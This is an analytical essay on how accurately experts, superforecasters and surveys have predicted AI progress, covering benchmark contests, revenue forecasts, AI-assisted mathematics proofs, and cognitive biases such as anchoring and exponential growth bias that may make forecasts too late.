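That conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala took one column to mean "this person is an expert", when it recorded how the person had arrived at the date. "Expert authority" was one of eight possible entries, and it covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and at least three others therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

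Armstrong then sorted the predictions made since 2000 by the predictor's background. The share who put general AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among people working specifically on it, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers, and 13% among everyone else. He called the data "incredibly sparse", but they suggest that the saying fits people who specialize in general AI better than it fits the field as a whole.

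The database also has a limitation that reclassifying predictions can't fix. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so researchers could score only predictions whose dates had passed, and all of those were necessarily too early. A prediction of 2150 might have been far too late, but nobody could have known. The 15 failures show that some early optimists were badly wrong, but not that experts as a group leaned towards early dates, because the other 80 predictions had not come due.

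### Benchmark contests, 2021 to 2023

Asking what score AI will reach by a fixed date avoids this problem, since the score can be higher or lower than the forecast. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group began a contest of this kind on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. It offered $5,000 in prizes for each of four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level.

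When the forecasts were made, the best model scored 6.9% on MATH. Forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 30, 2022, but a Google model reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%. Forecasters had considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks. The results on the other two benchmarks were less surprising. AI improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at recognising images altered to fool it.

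Google's result on the MATH benchmark came roughly three years earlier than the forecasters expected, since they had not predicted a score of about 52% until 2025. Google published the result on the day the question for 2022 closed. A day's delay would have made the 2022 forecast look far better, but the result would still have been roughly three years early.

Hypermind also limited how wide a range of outcomes people could enter, which may have made forecasters look more confident than they were. A separate forecast made without that limit provides a partial check. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for it from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

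Steinhardt suspects that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He was surprised by how *high* the Hypermind forecasts were, and someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But this is a guess, because no one recorded researchers' forecasts in advance.

Some forecasters became more accurate after a year of surprising results. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both fairly near the middle of his predicted ranges. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were roughly right on MATH but again far too low on MMLU.

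In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned a larger and more varied set of 111 questions, which Metaculus hosted. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. To look for bias, the grantmaker's analyst noted the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which each true value fell. If the forecasts were unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

Across all 69 questions, the crowd's forecasts were balanced between too high and too low, but the errors differed by subject. The crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Its economic forecasts were also slightly high, but chance could explain the difference. When the crowd was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th percentile and its median.

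The lack of overall bias therefore came from averaging across dissimilar questions, some of which had little to do with AI's abilities. Several questions about computing power concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers that appear in a given six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

The tournament's forecasts were modestly accurate. About 70% of them beat a guess that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. On Metaculus's usual measure, which rewards placing high probability near the true value, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site.

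Other Metaculus questions on AI give a similar impression. Metaculus analysed 64 yes-or-no questions using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Metaculus community scored 0.207. Metaculus was defending its own product against the charge that this is near chance, but its argument was reasonable. In its simulations, a crowd whose probabilities were all exactly right would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions had very uncertain outcomes.

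### Too low on AI, too high on hydrogen

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) drew 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of the 38 concern well-known tests of AI, including QuALITY, which asks questions about long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

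| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the outcomes were closely related, since all four depended on better language models. If a single pace of progress determined all four, the chance of them all happening would equal that of the least likely one, the olympiad gold, which was 1 in 43 for superforecasters and 1 in 12 for experts. Even on this more forgiving assumption, the superforecasters had given what happened a very low probability, while for the experts it was a fairly ordinary surprise.

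Both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $4.50 per kilogram from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. These forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount, 0.01 million tonnes.

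Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Experts may tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field, whatever it is. If so, the AI experts did better partly because their field happened to move quickly. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both were less accurate than simple rules such as continuing the current trend.

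### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey comes closest to a success. Epoch AI reports these medians for the end of 2025:

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer chores) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
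| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(OpenAI's o3 raised three of the starting scores while the survey was open, so later respondents saw higher ones.)

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right. The RE-Bench forecast may have been a little low, because the final score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested some rival models that might have beaten it. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents expected too much. They forecast 88%, which no single model reached. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run, so the forecast was close to those models' combined result.

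The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its risk ratings. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These answers have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, almost entirely because of the low probability for weapons. Three related questions are too few to support a broader conclusion.

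Respondents made their largest error on revenue, which they underestimated. They started from an outdated total of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated figure accounts for perhaps 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a single year, which few respondents had expected.

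Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly. They underestimated how much money AI would make, but overestimated how much the public would worry about it by a factor of about three. A few respondents expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the top problem, some because they thought AI would disrupt the job market.

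### LEAP's benchmark forecasts

LEAP's experts have done worse on benchmarks than AI Digest's mostly junior respondents. In LEAP's first surveys, which began in mid-2025, Murphy and colleagues asked what the best FrontierMath score would be by 2030. The median expert said 75% and the median member of the public said 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more, the level at which the organisers consider a benchmark saturated. Todd reports in his scorecard of recent forecasts that AI had scored 94% by September 2026, about four years ahead of the median expert's forecast.

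Todd, who was on the LEAP panel, forecast in August 2025 that the FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most other panelists' answers. AI Digest respondents had already forecast 40% for the end of 2025, a year earlier, and were right. A lack of public information can't explain the LEAP panelists' lower forecasts, because they answered later and knew more. AI Digest had recruited through its newsletter and social media, which attracted people who followed AI closely and expected fast progress. They were right to expect it in 2025, but might have overestimated progress in a slow year.

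AI systems overtook the forecasts for hard programming problems even faster. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, panelists forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the median forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

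The size of this error is uncertain. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. The best models had each solved one when the question went out, 14% corresponds to about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate could be anywhere between about 12% and 62% (a 95% confidence interval). The same reader noted that earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, so only two of GPT-5.2's five were new. Still, the question asked for the best score by any model, and a careful forecaster would have allowed for the likelihood that, with many models and few problems, at least one model would score high partly by luck. Todd gives a higher best score for the end of 2025, 53%, which may be because the set of problems changes over time.

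Forecasts on other LEAP questions erred in the same direction, but by less. According to Todd, most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

### The mathematics forecasts

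The largest error in the record concerns open problems in mathematics. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences forecast when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median forecast was about 2054, according to Todd.

LEAP's experts were more optimistic a few months later. Murphy and colleagues asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

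On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that settles one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof within 88 hours of the project's start, and an AI model then spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous and working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, who chose the problem, gave different groups of agents different versions of it and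 passed useful ideas between them.

Ten weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the next day that the code proves the hypothesis. They expressed "full confidence" in the proof in their announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

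The human contribution was larger for the Riemann hypothesis result than for Navier–Stokes. Alpöge guided Claude, Anthropic's AI model, over several months. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) quotes his statement that he found the proof "working with Claude". LEAP's wording covers both results because it requires only substantial assistance from AI. The ESPAI question was about AI solving a problem, and Navier–Stokes is the clearer case of that.

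The median expert on LEAP gave a 60% chance of a proof by 2040, which was a respectable answer to the question asked, but the proof came surprisingly early. If the experts thought the chance was the same every year, their forecast implies about 6% for the first year, which is roughly when the proof came. On the same assumption, the other survey's median forecast of even odds by 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Forecasters who expected AI to keep improving would have given the earliest years even less probability. Both surveys therefore implied that a proof in 2026 was unlikely, and by similar amounts, although their headline forecasts look very different.

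Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, gave such a result only a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Even the Navier–Stokes proof may not have changed expectations much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still put a solution to the Riemann hypothesis at 2035. Yudkowsky doesn't say which forecasters. It is also reasonable to expect any particular problem to be solved later than the first of several.

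### Who was too early?

According to Todd, one group, the leaders of AI companies, mostly erred the other way and were somewhat too optimistic about the 18 months to October 2026. As a correction, he suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18. The wait could therefore be three times as long as predicted, but the delay was at most a year, which is small next to the errors in the mathematics forecasts. The leaders' best-known predictions, of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, have mostly not come due.

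*AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress, also expected progress a little too early. Todd notes that its creators estimate events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as they described. At 80%, something the scenario placed three years ahead would take three years and nine months. But it underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

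Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd finds none. Those who got this right included people who doubted that better models would quickly transform the economy, and some of those who expected better models.

### How far does the pattern extend?

Todd's scorecard supports his conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI, but partly because of which forecasts he could score. Suppose someone in 2025 gave well-judged median dates of 2035 for 20 milestones. By late 2026, AI might have reached two or three of them. In a list of only the milestones reached, every forecast would be eight or nine years too late. The list can't yet include the other milestones, including those that will arrive after 2035.

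The ESPAI forecast of 2054 and LEAP's forecasts for 2030 and 2040 can be scored today only because AI reached those milestones early. Armstrong and Sotala's database has the opposite problem, since only predictions that were too early could be proved wrong. A writer could therefore quote the failed predictions of the 1960s to show that experts exaggerate, or ESPAI on mathematics to show that they are too timid. Respondents in ESPAI's 2023 round gave several other milestones at least even odds of being reached by 2028, and a fair scorecard would eventually include all of them, whether or not AI reaches them.

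Forecasts for a fixed date are better evidence, because they can be scored on that date whatever happens. The contests above contain 13 such forecasts of benchmark scores: four from Steinhardt's first year, three from XPT, five from AI Digest, and one from LEAP, for LiveCodeBench in 2026. Nine were clearly too low, two were nearly right and two were too high. If the 11 clear misses had been independent and equally likely to be too low or too high, the chance of at least nine being too low would have been about 3%.

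The 13 forecasts were not independent, though, because MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and XPT, and the same few advances in language models raised the scores on most of these tests. The forecasts may amount to only three or four separate surprises. Chance less easily explains the size of some misses, such as the 50.3% score on MATH when forecasters had expected 12.7%.

The direction of error also depends on the period. Open Philanthropy's post cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. An earlier set of 34 questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, showed no bias in either direction. The clearest underestimates all come from the years since, when progress was unusually quick. Todd says a big reason his early forecasts were too low is that in early 2025 it was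 unclear whether the recent speed-up would last. If it had faded, those forecasts might have looked about right.

There is good evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI's benchmark scores since 2021, especially in mathematics. The evidence is mixed for forecasts of revenue and other real-world effects, and there is almost none for forecasts of human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

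We also can't simply trust the long-range forecasts of whoever was most accurate in the short run. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. In XPT, accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous people thought the coming century would be. One of the next XPT questions to be resolved is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

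## Why have so many forecasts been too late?

Since 2021, AI milestones have arrived earlier than experts forecast more often than later, at least for benchmark scores and mathematics. If striking results had inflated experts' expectations, most milestones should have arrived later than forecast. However, forecasters can overreact to a new model and still be late if their original date was much too late, so the original dates also need explaining. Several known habits of judgement would produce late forecasts, as would some ordinary circumstances that involve no bias.

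### Starting from today's number

Anchoring could make forecasts too late by leading forecasters to start from the best current score and adjust upward too little.

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. Their median estimate was 25% when the wheel landed on 10 and 45% when it landed on 65, and paying them for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

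AI forecasters usually start from a relevant number that they know is too low. In *Are adjustments insufficient?*, Epley and Gilovich (2004) studied starting points that people supply themselves and know to be wrong but close. For example, someone asked for the freezing point of vodka might start from 0°C, where water freezes, and work down. People tended to adjust too little. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) suggests that they stop at the first value that seems plausible. If every score from 50% to 80% seems plausible for next year, a forecaster moving up from 35% will stop near 50%.

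Later research supports the anchoring effect better than it supports adjustment as the explanation. Simmons et al. (2010) defended adjustment, arguing that it is hard to detect when people aren't sure which way to adjust. But if people adjust step by step, those with less time should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four experiments with 898 participants and found no effect of time. In one experiment, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint of either twice or half the true length. High hints raised their estimates by 1,567 kilometres on average, and a strict time limit didn't significantly increase the hints' effect. FORRT's entry on *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, in an atlas of replications, lists one failed and one mixed attempt to repeat the 2006 findings.

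Anchoring was strong when Röseler and colleagues asked people to type in a number, but mostly disappeared when people marked a visual scale or chose between two answers. Forecasting surveys usually ask for a number, so anchoring could well affect them.

### Two accidents in the AI Digest survey

The AI Digest survey gave respondents current values to start from. It first listed the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software fixes, as 55%, but the organisers changed this to 71.7% several weeks later, after OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI found that some people who gave low forecasts had reasoned from the 55% figure.

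This is consistent with anchoring but doesn't isolate its effect, because people who answered later both saw a higher number and knew about o3, which was a good reason to raise their forecasts. The low baseline also can't have lowered the group's forecasts much, because the median was still above the final score.

The other accident was the outdated revenue baseline, which accounts for perhaps 40% of the shortfall in that forecast. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct baseline of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. A person who multiplies an outdated number by a reasonable growth rate is misinformed rather than anchored, because an anchored person would adjust too little even from the correct number.

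Anchoring does not explain other answers in the survey well. When respondents forecast how many Americans would call technology the country's top problem, their forecasts were much too far from the current value.

Tversky and Kahneman also blamed anchoring for overconfidence. When people state a range, they start from their best guess and don't move far enough in either direction. In early experiments, people chose ranges that they thought had a 98% chance of containing the answer, but about 30% of the answers fell outside. Some AI Digest respondents gave 80% ranges, and between 58% and 87% of these contained the result, depending on the question. The average across the seven questions was about 77%, close to the intended 80%. The share was lowest for revenue, which grew fastest.

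### How people extend exponential growth

Revenue and time horizons grow exponentially, and most people are bad at extending such growth by intuition. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so if these are yearly figures, the figure five years after the last should be about 22,000.

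Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the answers with a formula. When a series really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people extend it as if the factor were

α × e^(βb)

Here α is usually close to 1, and β is the share of the growth exponent that people take into account. For most participants β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example b is 1, so with α at 1 a typical participant would predict

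148 × e^(5 × 0.20) ≈ 402

instead of 22,000. From a graph, the prediction would be about 181.

Forecasting one year at a time didn't help. According to Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people correctly multiplied at every step, but by much too small a number. In their experiment with 128 psychology students, extra data made the predictions worse. Students who saw seven points predicted values about a third as high as those who saw three points over the same range.

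Most people's predictions were much better when the series was reversed so that the numbers fell (22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403), and the best quarter were about right. One likely reason is that a falling series has already dropped most of the way to the answer, whereas the answer to a rising series is far larger than any number shown.

These participants were students who had 20 or 30 seconds for each problem, and in the experiment with falling numbers they were told not to use formal mathematics. An AI expert can use a calculator, but mathematical training doesn't entirely remove the bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that researchers have found it even in people with an advanced education in mathematics. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people, who extended straight lines accurately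 but underestimated noisy exponential curves. Errors were smaller among people who knew more mathematics and among those who saw the data on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth looks like a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* also found that a logarithmic scale helped, in an experiment during the Covid pandemic, when exponential growth was constantly in the news.

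The bias can also distort people's picture of the past. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues (2020) asked people in March 2020 to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose in nearly a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Nobody appears to have tested whether AI forecasters remember progress this way, but if they do, they will underestimate how fast AI has improved recently, even before they try to extend the trend.

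### Four ways to extend a time horizon

LEAP's forecast of the 80% time horizon allows a rough check on AI experts. The horizon was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, and 8.4 months remained in the year. These are the year-end horizons that different methods give:

| Method, starting from 1.5 hours | End of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Double every seven months | 3.4 hours |
| Double every four months | 6.4 hours |
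| Take the current pace of a four-month doubling and continue in a straight line | 3.7 hours |
| Use a fifth of the four-month trend's exponent, like Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants | 2.0 hours |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The expert median matches the seven-month doubling time that held until mid-2024, after which it fell to four months. Experts may therefore have extrapolated the growth correctly but used an outdated rate.

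The match does not prove that the experts reasoned this way. A forecaster who extended the recent pace in a straight line would have given nearly the same answer, and so would one who knew about the four-month trend and expected it to slow down. The experts may also have used many different methods and produced a median of 3.4 hours by chance. But all three medians are well above 2.0 hours, so the typical panelist does not seem to have been as insensitive to growth as the participants in the 1975 experiments.

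METR's May 8 reading of 3 hours 6 minutes was for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, and Todd says that AI had already reached three hours in April. If so, the 1.5-hour baseline was out of date almost from the start, much like AI Digest's revenue figure. Starting from the new reading, even a seven-month doubling gives

3.1 × 2^(7.8 ÷ 7) ≈ 6.7 hours

by the end of the year. In this case a stale starting point could have lowered the forecast about as much as a slow growth rate. (The calculation may be too generous, because part of a new record can be measurement error.) Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9.

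### From 2% to 4% is a big step

Benchmark scores cause a different problem, because they can't go above 100%. When AI improves steadily, its score on a hard test usually rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this S-shaped curve with the formula

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

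where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α depends on how varied the problems are. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the growth experiments.) Rearranging it gives

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. On this model, equal improvements in capability produce equal steps in log-odds, but not in percentage points. Some examples:

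| Change in score | Step in percentage points | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |

Measured in log-odds, a rise in score from 2% to 4% is nearly as large an improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, and about three and a half times as large as a rise from 10% to 12%. Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who expects two more points every six months will predict 12% two years later. If the log-odds keep rising at the same rate, the score will be about 42%.

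Todd says he made this mistake in his early forecasts, because he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% was like going from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected this and his misjudgement of how fast the trend was, and he reports that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is one person's explanation after the fact, but it is unusually direct evidence of how a forecaster went wrong.

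The same mistake makes forecasts too high near the top of the scale, where each extra point is harder to gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, o3 had raised the best score by about 17 points. Adding another 17 gives 88%, which was the median forecast. Repeating the same step in log-odds gives 84%, and the actual result was 80.9%. The match between the median forecast and the 17-point step may be a coincidence, because respondents who expected high scores gave other reasons. Some said that AI companies worked especially hard on this benchmark, and others that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve.

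Misreading the scale also can't fully explain why forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark in 2022. The score rose by 2.6 in log-odds in under a year, more than three times the increase from 10% to 20%. Even a forecaster who understood the scale perfectly would have needed a reason to expect such rapid progress.

### Expecting the old trend to return

In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether the recent speed-up would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

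At the time, it was reasonable for forecasters to doubt that faster progress was real or would last. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capabilities of leading models began improving 1.95 times as fast as before in April 2024. But when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, so a forecaster looking at a few months of faster progress had good reason to suspect a false alarm. Exponential growth also tends to level off eventually, as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect.

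A forecaster who thinks the seven-month and four-month doubling times are equally likely might answer the LEAP question with the point midway between the two results, measured in doublings, which is about 4.7 hours. This forecast will look too cautious if the fast trend continues and too bold if the slow one returns, but neither outcome would show that even odds were a mistake.

Superforecasters may be especially inclined to expect the old pattern to return. They earned their reputation mostly on questions such as whether a leader will lose office by a certain date, where "no change" is often the safest answer. According to Todd, they and the general public underestimated recent AI progress the most. For a time horizon, though, "no change" could mean staying at 1.5 hours or continuing to double at the same rate, and the two assumptions lead to very different forecasts.

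This explanation is still a guess, and some evidence counts against it. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected the eight-hour milestone to arrive two years earlier than experts did. The superforecasters' caution also made them more accurate than the experts on hydrogen and carbon capture.

### Any model, any problem

Another possible cause, which has received less attention, is that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many attempts will work. This matters because many AI milestones count as reached when any model from any company succeeds.

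Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag where 10% of the marbles were red. The chance of winning was 52%, but most people preferred a simple bet with a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the 10% and don't adjust far enough.

Six Millennium Prize Problems were still open in 2024. Suppose that AI had a 10% chance of solving each one by some date, and that the six were independent. The chance of solving at least one would be

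1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

A forecaster who pictured AI working on one famous problem could easily answer closer to 10%. The six chances are related, though, so the total would be below 47%.

The AI Digest survey contains a likely example. Under OpenAI's framework, a model's risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons could rise to "high" in two ways. The model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or it could give someone with only basic training enough help to create a known kind. Epoch AI found that many respondents argued the first would be difficult. They seem to have been right, but the rating rose anyway, and GPT-5.2 appears to have met the second condition.

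People make the opposite mistake when several things must all go right. In the same experiment, most people passed up the 50% bet for one with a 48% chance, which was to draw seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red. HLMI is this kind of milestone because machines must be able to do every task. The same habit of judgement could make forecasts too late for an open mathematics problem and too early for HLMI. That would fit the recent misses and the failed predictions of the 1960s, but no one has tested it on AI forecasts.

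### Explanations that need no bias

The simplest alternative to bias is that progress sped up. Suppose a milestone is five doublings away. At seven months per doubling, it should arrive in 35 months, but if the doubling time falls to four months just after the forecast, it will arrive in 20. The forecast would be 15 months too late even if the forecaster made no error in reasoning.

Even people who follow the trend closely expected slower progress. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that AI's progress at coding over the previous three to five months had been faster than they expected. Beyond benchmarks, they pointed to the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

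But a doubling of the pace can't by itself explain the largest errors. In December 2024, AI researchers estimated that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem in about 29 years. Progress at twice the expected speed would have cut that to about 15 years, but it took less than two.

Some tests were also easier for AI than they looked. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, forecasters can tell that a test is hard but learn little about how hard. Forecasters in 2025 had this problem with FrontierMath. Todd adds that he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. That belief about AI was mistaken, but it need not have come from bad reasoning.

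Who answers a survey also matters, but the best-known argument about this is that it should make experts' dates too early, perhaps by decades. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that optimists about AI are more likely to make a career of it. In a collection of published predictions, people working on general AI were about twenty years more optimistic than other AI researchers, though AI Impacts acknowledges that they might simply have known more. The recent record gives some support to that possibility. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, while experts expected slower progress than occurred and the public expected even slower progress.

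Finally, some respondents were in a hurry. Todd describes his own LEAP forecasts as rushed, and one AI Digest respondent called an answer "a naive guess". But haste should mainly cause random errors, making some dates too early and others too late. On RE-Bench, a few AI Digest respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the theoretical maximum. Epoch AI suspects that they hadn't considered the limit, in which case carelessness made them too optimistic. Haste would make forecasts too late on average only if hurried people relied on a number that was too low, such as the current score.

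### What would tell these explanations apart?

Most of these explanations predict late forecasts, so further examples of late forecasts won't help much in choosing between them. They differ in what else they predict:

| Explanation | What else we should find |
|---|---|
| Anchoring on the current score | People randomly shown a higher starting number give higher forecasts |
| Underestimating exponential growth | Forecasts improve when people see the same trend on a logarithmic graph or as a falling quantity |
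| Misreading percentages | Forecasts are too low near 0% and too high near 100% |
| Expecting the old trend to return | Forecasters asked for a growth rate give one below the recent rate |
| Overlooking alternatives | Forecasts for "any problem" are later than the same people's forecasts for each problem imply |
| Real acceleration | A fixed rule applied to the same data is late by about as much |
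| Haste | Hurried answers are more scattered, but no later on average |

In the SWE-Bench accident, the number and the news changed together, so an experiment on anchoring would have to separate them. Every respondent could see the same full history of scores, including the latest. Before forecasting the score a year ahead, half would say whether it will be above 40%, and the other half whether it will be above 90%. Neither number is evidence about AI, so any difference between the groups' forecasts would come from the number they were given.

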